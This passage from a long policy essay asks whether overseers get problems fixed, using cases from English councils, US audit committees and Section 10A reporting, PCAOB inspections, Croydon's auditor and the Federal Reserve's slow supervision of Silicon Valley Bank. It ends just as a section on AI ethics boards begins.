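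The same director thought that councillors would keep neglecting the service until the penalties were harsher. Other officials doubted that any pressure would be enough, because one council had the money to hire educational psychologists but could not find any. An order to meet the 20-week limit would also add less than it seems, because the limit is already a legal duty, and the council that met it in 16% of cases was breaking the law in the rest.

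## Do audit committees get known weaknesses repaired?

Unlike an ombudsman, who writes to a council from outside, a company's audit committee works from the inside, because its members sit on the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American law has also given the committee its own sources of money and information. Many companies that report a serious accounting weakness later repair it, but some of the repairs don't last, and it is hard to tell how much the committee contributed to them.

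### What the committee controls

Before 2002, management often chose the outside auditor, so auditors depended for their fees on the people whose figures they were checking. The audit committee now chooses the auditor, and the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* also makes it responsible for setting the auditor's pay and settling the auditor's disagreements with management. If the two have discussed different ways of treating an item in the accounts, the committee must be told which one the auditor preferred. The committee can therefore learn about a dispute even after the auditor has given way.

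The committee's complaints procedure must let employees raise concerns anonymously. The committee also decides how much funding it needs for the auditor and its own advisers, and the company must provide it. England's reviewing officers had no comparable power and often had to ask the council's own solicitor for advice.

Most of these powers help the committee get information, which overseers with formal authority often lack. But the statute doesn't let the committee order the accounts department to change how it works. The committee has to press management to order the change, or persuade the rest of the board to act against management.

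### From discovery to repair

A company's internal controls are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. A *material weakness* is a fault in those controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error going unnoticed, even if no such error has happened yet. For example, if one clerk can both add suppliers to the payment system and approve payments to them, the clerk could invent a supplier and pay it for years.

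The auditor notices this in October and reports it in writing to management and the audit committee. If management divides the job between two people early enough to test the new arrangement before the financial year ends in December, the company can still describe its controls as effective. Otherwise, it must disclose the weakness in its annual report. At larger companies, the auditor also gives a separate opinion on the controls, which would be adverse in this case.

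Suppose management splits the job between two people in March. The auditor later tests a sample of payments, finds that two people handled each one, and gives a clean opinion at year-end. This is stronger verification than the English ombudsman gets from a council's own evidence.

The main pressure to repair a weakness comes from having to disclose it. Companies have a legal duty to keep adequate controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can be slow to enforce it. In January 2019 the SEC charged four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten consecutive years. Their penalties ranged from $35,000 to $200,000, which may well have been less than the cost of the accountants they needed.

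Auditors also find many weaknesses late. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, studied 8,648 annual company records from 2004 to 2013. An auditor that reported a weakness one year was more likely to report new ones the next. The new weaknesses were associated with errors in the previous year's accounts, which suggests that the weaknesses already existed then. When companies later corrected their accounts, only about 4% of cases had an auditor's report of a weakness in the same area in the year of the error. Calvin's explanation is that auditors short of time put off extra testing until the next audit, which auditing standards allow. A company may therefore have many weaknesses that its audit committee does not know about, even if few have been reported.

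### The one-day deadline

American law has a stricter procedure for auditors who find something illegal. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out who must report it to whom.

| Situation | What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor learns of a possible illegal act | The auditor judges whether it is likely, tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows | As soon as practicable |
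| The company fails to deal with a serious illegal act | The auditor reports to the whole board | As soon as practicable |
| The board receives this report | The company notifies the SEC and sends the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day |
| The auditor receives no copy | The auditor sends its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns | One more business day |

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should know by Wednesday. These last two steps are almost automatic, but the auditor must first conclude that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure is likely to justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report. The law sets no fixed deadline for reaching that conclusion, so an auditor who wants to avoid a confrontation can give management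 another month.

The law gives the auditor some reasons to report to the SEC. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what an auditor writes in the report, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send one.

Auditors and companies have seldom used the Section 10A procedure. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) counted six reports to the SEC by December 1999, almost four years after the rule took effect. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted 29 by May 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC had taken action against eight of the 29 companies, was investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. By comparison, it was then handling about 600 enforcement cases a year, roughly 140 of them involving accounting or auditing.

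The number of reports has stayed low. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years. This may be a rough figure that nobody has recalculated, because an SEC statement from when the rule was 15 years old gives the same average. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review* (2025) confirms that fewer than ten arrive each year, too few for the rule to count as a "collection of information" under federal paperwork law.

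The accounting profession says few reports are sent because management or the board usually acts once the auditor raises the problem, GAO reported in 2003. The SEC also thinks the procedure gives auditors leverage over management. As with the similar defence of Cafcass's few referrals, the objection is that auditors who keep quiet also send no reports. In seven cases brought by May 2003, the SEC alleged that auditors had kept quiet. It had settled six of them, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked GAO to count the reports, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats.

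The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't check the explanation. The journalist Francine McKenna (2012) asked the SEC how many reports it had received between January 2007 and September 2011, which covers the financial crisis. The SEC refused to release the records. When she asked about cases against auditors for failing to report in the same period, the SEC searched its systems and found none.

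### What goes with a faster repair

Material weaknesses are easier to study, because companies have to disclose them. Goh (2009), in *Audit Committees, Boards of Directors and Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, followed 208 American companies that had disclosed at least one between July 2003 and December 2004. Goh sorted them by their auditors' next two annual opinions on their controls. Seventy-six companies were fast, receiving clean opinions both times, and 73 were slow, failing the first time and passing the second. The other 59 still had not repaired everything by the second opinion.

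Goh then used ordered logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of a faster repair, holding the others constant. Each extra member of the audit committee multiplied the odds by about 1.75 (the coefficient was 0.56, and e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). If a company had a 50% chance of a fast repair, a similar company with one more member would have a chance of about 64%. The kind of weakness made a much larger difference. A severe one, such as senior managers overriding the controls, reduced the odds by almost 90%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 10%.

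Companies also made faster repairs when more committee members had run a business or supervised finance staff. Having more accountants on the committee made no detectable difference. Goh suggests that getting management to finish the work may depend more on experience of supervising people than on technical knowledge. The committee's independence made no detectable difference either, but 90% of the companies had fully independent committees, which left few others to compare them with. Hiring an experienced new finance chief within a year more than doubled the odds of a prompt repair.

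In a larger study, *Corporate governance attributes and remediation of internal control material weaknesses*, Mitra and Hossain (2011) examined 528 companies whose auditors had reported weaknesses in 2004–06. Companies were more likely to repair the weaknesses if their boards were diligent or independent of the chief executive. But share ownership generally mattered more than board characteristics other than diligence. Repairs were more likely where managers, institutions or a dominant shareholder held larger stakes, perhaps because these owners had more to lose.

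### Why larger committees may not cause repairs

Such figures can be misleading. In one of Goh's comparisons, the audit committees of companies that failed to repair their weaknesses met more often than those of the other companies, probably because these companies were in worse trouble rather than because meetings prevent repairs.

The more favourable results have the same problem. A well-run company may find it easier both to recruit directors and to repair its controls. If so, adding a director to a badly run company would achieve little. Goh allowed for profitability, complexity and several other differences between companies, but no study can allow for everything that makes a company well run.

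Another limitation is that Goh measured each committee at the end of the repair period, so a company might have enlarged its committee as part of the repairs. To test this, Goh compared how committees and boards had changed at fast and slow companies since the companies found their weaknesses. Most changes were similar in both groups, but growth in committee size differed, which weakens the finding on committee size, the one that had looked most useful.

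Some of the worst cases are missing from the sample too. Goh had to leave out 74 companies that had ended their SEC registration and 30 that had filed their annual reports late or not at all. The sample also excludes any company whose committee prevented every material weakness. Goh acknowledges that the study does not establish cause and effect, and Mitra and Hossain acknowledge the same of theirs. A rule that made some companies enlarge their committees but exempted similar companies would provide better evidence.

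### Repairs that do not last

These studies treat a prompt repair as a success. Andrew Imdieke, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, had reason to doubt this from his time as director of internal audit at the bookseller Borders. He had seen companies report a weakness in how they counted their inventory, announce that they had fixed it, and then correct their accounts a year later because of the same problem.

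Imdieke examined company filings from 2004 to 2018 for weaknesses that a company reported one year and not the next. Companies that declared a weakness fixed in less than a year were significantly more likely to turn out later not to have fixed it, the Mendoza College of Business reports. They had not given the new control time to operate, or tested whether it worked. Imdieke also found that making one limited change was not enough. More executives and directors left after failed repairs.

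Goh's measure partly guards against this, because a company counted as fast only if its auditor gave it clean opinions two years running. Even so, a committee that presses for speed may get only an early announcement of a repair. To find out more, it would have to ask how long the new control has been running and who has tested it. Imdieke found that auditors rarely seemed to challenge companies that disclosed little about their repairs, and that the SEC rarely pursued companies that disclosed nothing.

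A company can also stop reporting a weakness without fully repairing it. Companies don't have to disclose faults less serious than a material weakness, and classifying a fault is a matter of judgement. A small improvement may be enough to turn a material weakness into a lesser one. Imdieke could not rule out that some of the repairs in his study were of this kind.

### What members say and whom they support

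Interviews suggest what committees do between filings. For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Mark Beasley and three colleagues interviewed 42 audit committee members at American public companies. Many said they worked hard at monitoring and tried to avoid joining committees that existed for show. But the interviews also contained signs of the ceremonial oversight that Meyer and Rowan described, and the mix of substance and ceremony varied by task. Since the members were describing their own work, the signs of ceremony are probably more reliable evidence than the claims of hard work.

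Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 auditors about audit committees for a study published in 2010. The auditors thought that committees had become much more active and knowledgeable since 2002. But they said that management still strongly influenced which auditor a company hired or dismissed, and that committees often stayed passive when the auditor and management disagreed, even though the law makes the committee responsible for both matters.

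More recent interviews suggest that management's opinion still affects how audit committees judge the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American audit firms, spoke to more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, informal discussions with management play a meaningful part in the chairs' assessments. This is reasonable up to a point, because management works with the auditor every day, but an auditor who expects management to comment on its performance has a reason to be agreeable to management.

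Todd DeZoort has used experiments to find out when audit committee members support the auditor. In 2001 he and Steven Salterio gave 68 members a case in which the auditor wanted the accounts to reflect the economic substance of a transaction, while management relied on its form. Members who knew more about auditing, or had more experience as independent directors, gave the auditor more support. Members who were also senior managers tended to favour management.

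Judging an accounting dispute and making managers finish a repair are different tasks, so the benefit of knowing about auditing need not conflict with Goh's finding that accountants made no difference. A committee may need different people for each task.

In later experiments with Dana Hermanson and Richard Houston, DeZoort found that members supported the auditor more when the disputed figure was precise than when it was an estimate, and more after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than before it. These experiments may overstate how often committees stand up to management, because members who side with the auditor in a hypothetical dispute don't have to face the chief executive at the next meeting.

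### Twelve months to avoid publicity

An audit committee relies heavily on its auditor, and the auditor may have weaknesses too. The PCAOB inspects a selection of each firm's audits, as well as the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains, supervises and rewards its staff. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its criticisms of the quality controls stay secret if the firm deals with them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months.

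Suppose inspectors find that a firm promotes partners who win clients, even if their audits are poor. The PCAOB can publish this criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem within a year, so a firm that cares about its reputation has a good reason to fix it. If the PCAOB published every criticism immediately, the firm would be embarrassed whether or not it improved.

The disadvantage is that companies may hire the firm during that year without knowing about the problem. They may not find out afterwards either, because the PCAOB can accept substantial progress made in good faith, so a finding that stays secret hasn't necessarily been fixed. Some audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that their auditors discuss these findings openly with them, but those committees have to rely on the firm's own account.

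Publication can also come very late. In October 2011, more than two years after the 12 months had run out, the PCAOB released its criticisms of Deloitte from a May 2008 report. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms to have such criticisms released.

Publication does seem to reduce audit firms' business. Albert Nagy found in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014) that firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality control. But these firms had failed to correct their faults in time, so some clients may have left because of bad audits rather than the publicity. A large multinational would find it harder to leave, since only a few firms can audit it.

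It is less clear that publicity improves audits. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman studied a different kind of exposure, a disciplinary order that the PCAOB published against Deloitte in December 2007. They found that Deloitte then had more trouble keeping and attracting clients, and that its fees grew more slowly. But they found no difference in audit quality between Deloitte and its largest rivals, before or after the order. The publicity may have punished a firm whose audits were no worse than its rivals'.

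The 12-month rule is still law, and only Congress can change it. It may soon apply to more of what inspectors find, because the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, plans to have them spend less time on individual audits and more on quality controls (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The PCAOB publishes only the faults in individual audits straight away, so the public could learn less from each inspection. The PCAOB seems aware of the problem, because it asked how its public reports should change (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026).

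The PCAOB is also relaxing its standard for firms' quality controls. The original version required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their controls. The board proposed dropping this requirement in June (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*) and voted to ease the standard in September (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

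Firms also have less reason to fear punishment than before. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counted 39 SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The SEC brought only two of the 39.

Canada's audit regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), began publishing inspection reports on individual firms in March 2026. It found significant faults in 23% of the audit files it inspected in 2025, down from 34% in 2023 (CPAB, 2026). Publication can't explain much of this improvement, because the share had already fallen to 24% by 2024. Results for the next few years will be more informative about its effect, especially if the American figures move differently.

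### Warnings that a council must discuss in public

Auditors of English councils can raise a problem publicly without waiting for the council to miss a deadline. Under the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, an auditor can make a *statutory recommendation*, which the council must consider at a public meeting within a month. Councillors must decide whether to accept it and what to do. For more serious problems, the auditor can issue a *public interest report*, which the council must consider in the same way. In either case, the council may refuse to act, but it must publish its decision.

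This only helps if the auditor uses the power early enough. Croydon, a borough in south London, had very low financial reserves, and its auditor, Grant Thornton, had raised concerns about them in its ordinary audit reports. The council had also lent about £200 million to a housing company it owned, which had paid it no dividends. Councillors on several committees, including the one responsible for audit, had opportunities to challenge this but did not press hard enough.

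Grant Thornton issued a public interest report in October 2020 that described "collective corporate blindness" to how serious the council's position was and how urgently it needed to act. On 11 November, before councillors had met to discuss the report, the council's finance director issued a *section 114 notice*, a formal declaration that the council could not balance its budget. The notice stopped all new spending except on essential services.

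The public meeting therefore came too late to prevent the crisis. An earlier one might have helped, since councillors would have had to explain in public why they were still lending to the housing company. But they had already heard the warnings, and they might have accepted the recommendations and then done little about them. After the report, the council accepted Grant Thornton's recommendations and drew up an action plan. It also needed the government's permission to borrow up to £120 million for its running costs, and in November 2022 it declared that it could not balance the next year's budget either.

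## Why did bank supervisors with full powers not act in time?

Croydon's auditor could make councillors discuss a warning but could not make them act on it. American bank supervisors can order a bank to correct a problem, fine it and remove its managers. They had these powers over Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, and had spent years recording its weaknesses. They had taken no enforcement action by the time SVB failed on 10 March 2023.

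### How rising interest rates ruined the bank

SVB's customers were mostly start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Investors put large sums into these businesses during the pandemic, the businesses deposited the money at SVB, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. At the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

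SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. Suppose a bank buys a ten-year bond for $100, and the bond pays $1.50 a year. If new $100 bonds start to pay $4.50 a year, the old one will sell for only about $76. The bank will still get its $100 back after ten years, so accounting rules let it keep the bond on its books at $100 if it intends to hold it until then. But it can hold the bond that long only if depositors leave their money in the bank.

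Interest rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) estimates the loss to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

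### From a finding to an order

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised SVB together with the state of California. Its examiners usually begin with a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a confidential written notice of a problem that they expect the bank to correct within a reasonable time. If the problem is urgent, they issue a *matter requiring immediate attention* (MRIA).

Supervisors can also lower the bank's rating. Under the CAMELS system, they grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can limit which businesses the bank's parent company may enter.

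The strongest step is enforcement, which can be informal or formal. In an informal action, such as a *memorandum of understanding* (MOU), the bank agrees in writing to fix a list of problems. A formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order, is legally binding, and regulators can fine a bank that disobeys it.

An MRA falls between a recommendation and a binding order. It carries no penalty of its own, but American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that MRAs often work as mandates. Banks have a reason to comply because the examiners who write MRAs also influence their ratings.

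The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which examined Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), could issue ratings itself, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. For a bank with more than $100 billion in assets, it also needed their approval for any enforcement action.

### What the supervisors found and what they postponed

The Fed published a review of its own supervision seven weeks after the failure (Federal Reserve, 2023), led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. In his covering letter, Barr called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank", but admitted that supervisors had not been forceful enough. The dates below come from the review.

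| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | SVB breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off | Rated its management satisfactory every year, while scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40% |
| 2021 | Its information technology was weak | Told SVB to expect an MOU, then dropped the idea |
| November 2021 | Its liquidity planning had basic faults | Issued six findings but left the rating alone |
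| May 2022 | Its risk management was "not effective" | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | It repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
| August 2022 | Its governance was deficient | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Its interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
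| February 2023 | Staff told the Board that SVB had significant safety risks | Had still not finished the MOU or the downgrade |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB failed with 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers | Had an MOU in draft |

Supervisors began work on a memorandum of understanding (MOU) for Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in August 2022, according to regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). An MOU is only an informal enforcement action, yet SVB still hadn't received it more than seven months later.

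The supervisors were less well informed than the 31 findings suggest. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, counted 54 MRAs and MRIAs between 2019 and the failure. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, she said that none of them dealt with SVB's core interest-rate and liquidity risks. The timeline does include six findings on liquidity and one on interest rates, but these were criticisms of SVB's planning and models, not of the bank for holding too many long-term bonds when its depositors could leave overnight.

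Supervisors noticed problems with interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. Until November 2022 they raised these problems only as written advice or spoken remarks, which are weaker than a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA).

Faster enforcement in 2022 might not have saved SVB. By that autumn its bonds had lost much of their value, and an order could not have reversed the loss. It might have made the bank raise capital before its customers panicked, or prepare to borrow from the Fed in an emergency. The Fed's reviewers thought that better preparation for borrowing would probably not have prevented the failure, though it could have made it more orderly. An order in 2021 to buy fewer long-term bonds would have helped far more, but supervisors would have had to justify it while the bank was making record profits.

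### The causes in the Fed's own review

The reviewers thought that supervisors had spent too long gathering evidence and seeking consensus. In November 2021, for example, staff agreed that SVB's liquidity problems were basic, but they had rated the bank satisfactory in July and wondered whether it was reasonable to change the rating so soon. They had come to treat their own earlier judgement as the baseline, much as NASA had with the shuttle.

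SVB also came under stricter supervision late. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, and the Fed raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. These changes delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. In 2021 a new team of about 20 took over from about eight people. The team needed time to learn about the bank and received a six-month extension for its first ratings. SVB's first stress test by the Fed was not due until 2024.

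The most disputed cause is a change in attitude under Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required this. In 2021 staff dropped the MOU on information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it, which means they believed q in the escalation inequality was low.

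Staff who had failed to act had an interest in blaming a policy from above, so their accounts should be read with some caution. The reviewers acknowledged that it was hard to judge how much the policy change had affected SVB, and that the root cause of the delays was "difficult to ascertain".

### Did supervisors lack insight, or rules?

The Federal Reserve inspector general's September 2023 report puts more weight on what examiners failed to look at. Examiners of large banks tended to concentrate on how a bank managed its risks, and did not look closely enough at how rising interest rates were affecting SVB's bonds. Both the bank and its supervisors seem to have assumed that depositors were loyal and would stay. The inspector general also found that the earlier team had too few examiners and little experience of large, complex banks, and that the handover to the new team went badly. The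 Board accepted all seven of the report's recommendations.

*Bank Supervision* (March 2024), a report by the federal audit office GAO, found that the Fed's procedures for moving from a finding to enforcement were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria. Examiners had no rule such as "if a bank leaves a serious finding open for a year, start enforcement", so each team had to decide how long to wait.

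GAO found a similar weakness at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises some banks. It supervised Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB. The FDIC later told its examiners to consider escalating any concern that recurred or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Had it been in place, that guidance would have applied to Signature as early as 2019, but examiners could still have decided not to escalate. FDIC officials told GAO that they intended to make escalation a requirement.

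GAO interviewed 109 examiners for *Bank Supervision* (2024), a second report with the same main title. Some at the FDIC complained that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them. GAO also pointed out that the Fed had never finished an early-intervention rule that Congress had wanted in force by January 2012.

These explanations point to different remedies. Examiners need better analysis if they missed the danger, whereas a clear rule might help if they saw it and hesitated. The rule might help less than GAO hopes, because even a precise rule can fail when the people applying it can choose how to describe the facts. SVB broke an existing regulation when it failed its stress tests, and the Fed's reviewers thought this should have led to an MRIA, but supervisors avoided issuing one by calling the shortfall operational.

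The Fed has been slow to correct its own procedures. In August 2026, 29 months after GAO recommended measurable criteria for escalation, Fed staff said they were still evaluating the matter.

### Was deregulation to blame?

Critics thought Barr's conclusion was convenient. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* criticised the Fed for blaming the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest-rate rises. Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected that one board member had produced the report without review by the others, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*.

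After Bowman became vice chair for supervision, the Fed hired a consultancy, Starling, to re-examine SVB's failure. Starling's first findings, which Bowman announced in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. But staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor Quarles caused the delays.

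Starling's second set of findings was less critical of the staff, who had taken substantial action. Their action had not solved the problems because responsibility was divided between the Board and the regional Reserve Banks (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026)). Even the people who had held Bowman's post disagreed about its powers. Three of the four described it as an executive role, while the other thought authority was shared across the system.

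The new review has its own independence problems. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's connections to Quarles, and a letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website points out that Bowman voted for the 2019 rule that relaxed requirements for banks like SVB. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they are better read as a different interpretation of familiar evidence than as new evidence.

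Deregulation probably weakened the bank. The Fed's reviewers calculated that under the pre-2019 rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, which would have forced it to change course. They conceded that SVB might have limited its growth to avoid those rules. The rule change also delayed the large-bank team's arrival. But deregulation explains less well why supervisors spent months drafting an MOU after August 2022. Quarles had left the post in October 2021, and Barr held it by August 2022. A cautious culture can outlast the person who encouraged it, but neither review shows how much of the caution dated from Quarles's time.

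### Prompt corrective action

Since the early 1990s, American banking law has contained an automatic trigger, called *prompt corrective action*, meant to prevent this kind of hesitation. It requires regulators to take increasingly severe measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their book value and paid its debts.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $8 billion in capital, and its borrowers start to default. The table uses the thresholds that were in force when SVB failed. It covers only one of the measures in the law, capital as a share of assets.

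| Total losses | Capital as a share of assets | Category | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | Well capitalised | None |
| $3.5 billion | 4.7% | Adequately capitalised | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| $4.5 billion | 3.7% | Undercapitalised | The bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital |
| $5.5 billion | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised | Regulators must go further, for example by making it sell shares or replace directors |
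| $6.5 billion | 1.6% | Critically undercapitalised | Regulators must normally take it over within 90 days |

Now suppose that the borrowers all pay but the bank's bonds lose $9 billion in market value. If the bank has classified them as bonds it will hold to maturity, its books still show $8 billion in capital, so the ratio stays at 8% and triggers no action. If depositors then demand their money and the bank has to sell the bonds, it takes the $9 billion loss at once, which is more than all its capital.

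SVB was in much the same position. On paper it was comfortably capitalised at the end of 2022, with $15.5 billion in equity, about 7% of its assets. But its unrecognised bond losses exceeded its capital, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The pre-2019 rules would have made SVB count some of these losses, reducing its regulatory capital by $1.9 billion. That is less than 1% of its assets, so the trigger probably would not have applied under those rules either.

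GAO and others have criticised prompt corrective action since the 1990s because a bank's capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble. GAO concludes that the rule has not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. But the rule may do more good than those losses suggest, because they come only from banks that failed and leave out any bank that raised capital early to stay above a threshold.

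Regulators may also have acted too late on United Fidelity Bank in Indiana, which they closed on 27 November 2026. The FDIC expects to lose $1.83 billion on the bank, which had about $5.9 billion in assets in September, according to Mint's *US regulators shut Indiana-based United Fidelity Bank* (2026). If regulators had closed it while it still had real capital, the loss should have been close to zero. The FDIC did not explain the failure in its announcement. The capital trigger may have come too late, or the bank's accounts may have hidden the losses.

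GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on other warning signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management, but as of February 2026 Congress had not acted. A trigger based on growth would have flagged SVB, whose assets grew by 198% in two years, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks. It would also have flagged some fast-growing banks that were sound.

Banks can also manipulate a measure once it has consequences. When SVB breached its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, its managers changed their model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay instead of changing the bank's bond holdings. A standard measure of liquidity was also misleading, because it counted SVB's large uninsured deposits as a stable source of funding. A trigger based on poor management would depend on supervisors' ratings, which they were slow to lower at SVB.

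### The case for fewer findings

Bowman, by contrast, thinks SVB's supervisors wrote so many findings about paperwork and procedure that they neglected the risks that could destroy the bank. Bankers also complain that examiners use confidential findings to impose requirements that should go through public rulemaking. Both complaints have some merit. A bank with 31 open findings can spend a lot of effort closing the easy ones, as English child-protection boards did with their long lists of recommendations.

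In new principles released in November 2025, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. In early 2026 it began reviewing outstanding supervisory findings (MRAs and MRIAs), planning to drop those that did not fit the principles (Mint's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*). It could also turn a finding into an observation, which a bank does not have to resolve.

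The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further and adopted a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), examiners may issue an MRA if a bank has broken a banking law, or if it has acted imprudently in a way that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. To take enforcement action over an "unsafe or unsound practice", the agencies must show that material harm has occurred or is *likely*, or that there is a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

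Anything weaker becomes an observation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains that OCC examiners can't escalate an observation just because the bank ignored it, although they can consider it when rating the bank. Examiners must also close an MRA once they confirm the correction, without waiting to see whether it lasts. This is risky, given how often companies' quick repairs to their accounting controls failed, though a repeated problem is at least grounds for escalation.

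Opponents told the agencies that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. Some argued that poor procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience, and cited SVB as a reason to concentrate on financial risk. They went ahead even though state supervisors had asked them to wait for the Fed to adopt a matching rule.

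Other critics worry that the change will discourage examiners from challenging banks. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that some examiners took Bowman's policies to mean they should not be tough on banks, and that managers sidelined some examiners after banks complained to her. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, warned that staff would notice if colleagues who pushed harder were reprimanded and missed promotion. If he is right, the reforms will strengthen the fear of acting that Starling blamed for the delays at SVB.

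The SVB case suggests that the reform could direct examiners to the right risk but also make them wait longer for proof. The inspector general also thought that examiners paid too much attention to process and too little to the bonds, which favours a narrower focus. But the new standard would not have made it easy to act in 2021. Interest rates were close to zero, and as late as the first half of 2022 SVB expected to earn more when they rose. An examiner would have had to show that a steep rise was reasonably foreseeable, and that depositors who had always been loyal would leave. Some of the findings on governance and technology might have been downgraded to observations.

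Bowman has also tried to speed up decisions. Examiners now send monthly reports on unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. In October 2026 she announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026)). These changes address the confusion over authority that both the Fed's review and Starling described, but they don't set a deadline for acting on a report.

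Regulators are still extending these changes. *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) reports that on 4 December regulators finalised revisions to a key bank rating system to give less weight to non-financial matters. The Fed's standard for findings exists only as guidance, so a future vice chair could reverse it more easily than the FDIC and OCC could undo their rule.

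## What became of the advice of AI ethics boards?

Unlike bank supervisors, most AI ethics boards can't order anyone to do anything. They depend on the company or public body that appointed them to bring them projects, listen to their advice, and tell them what happened afterwards.

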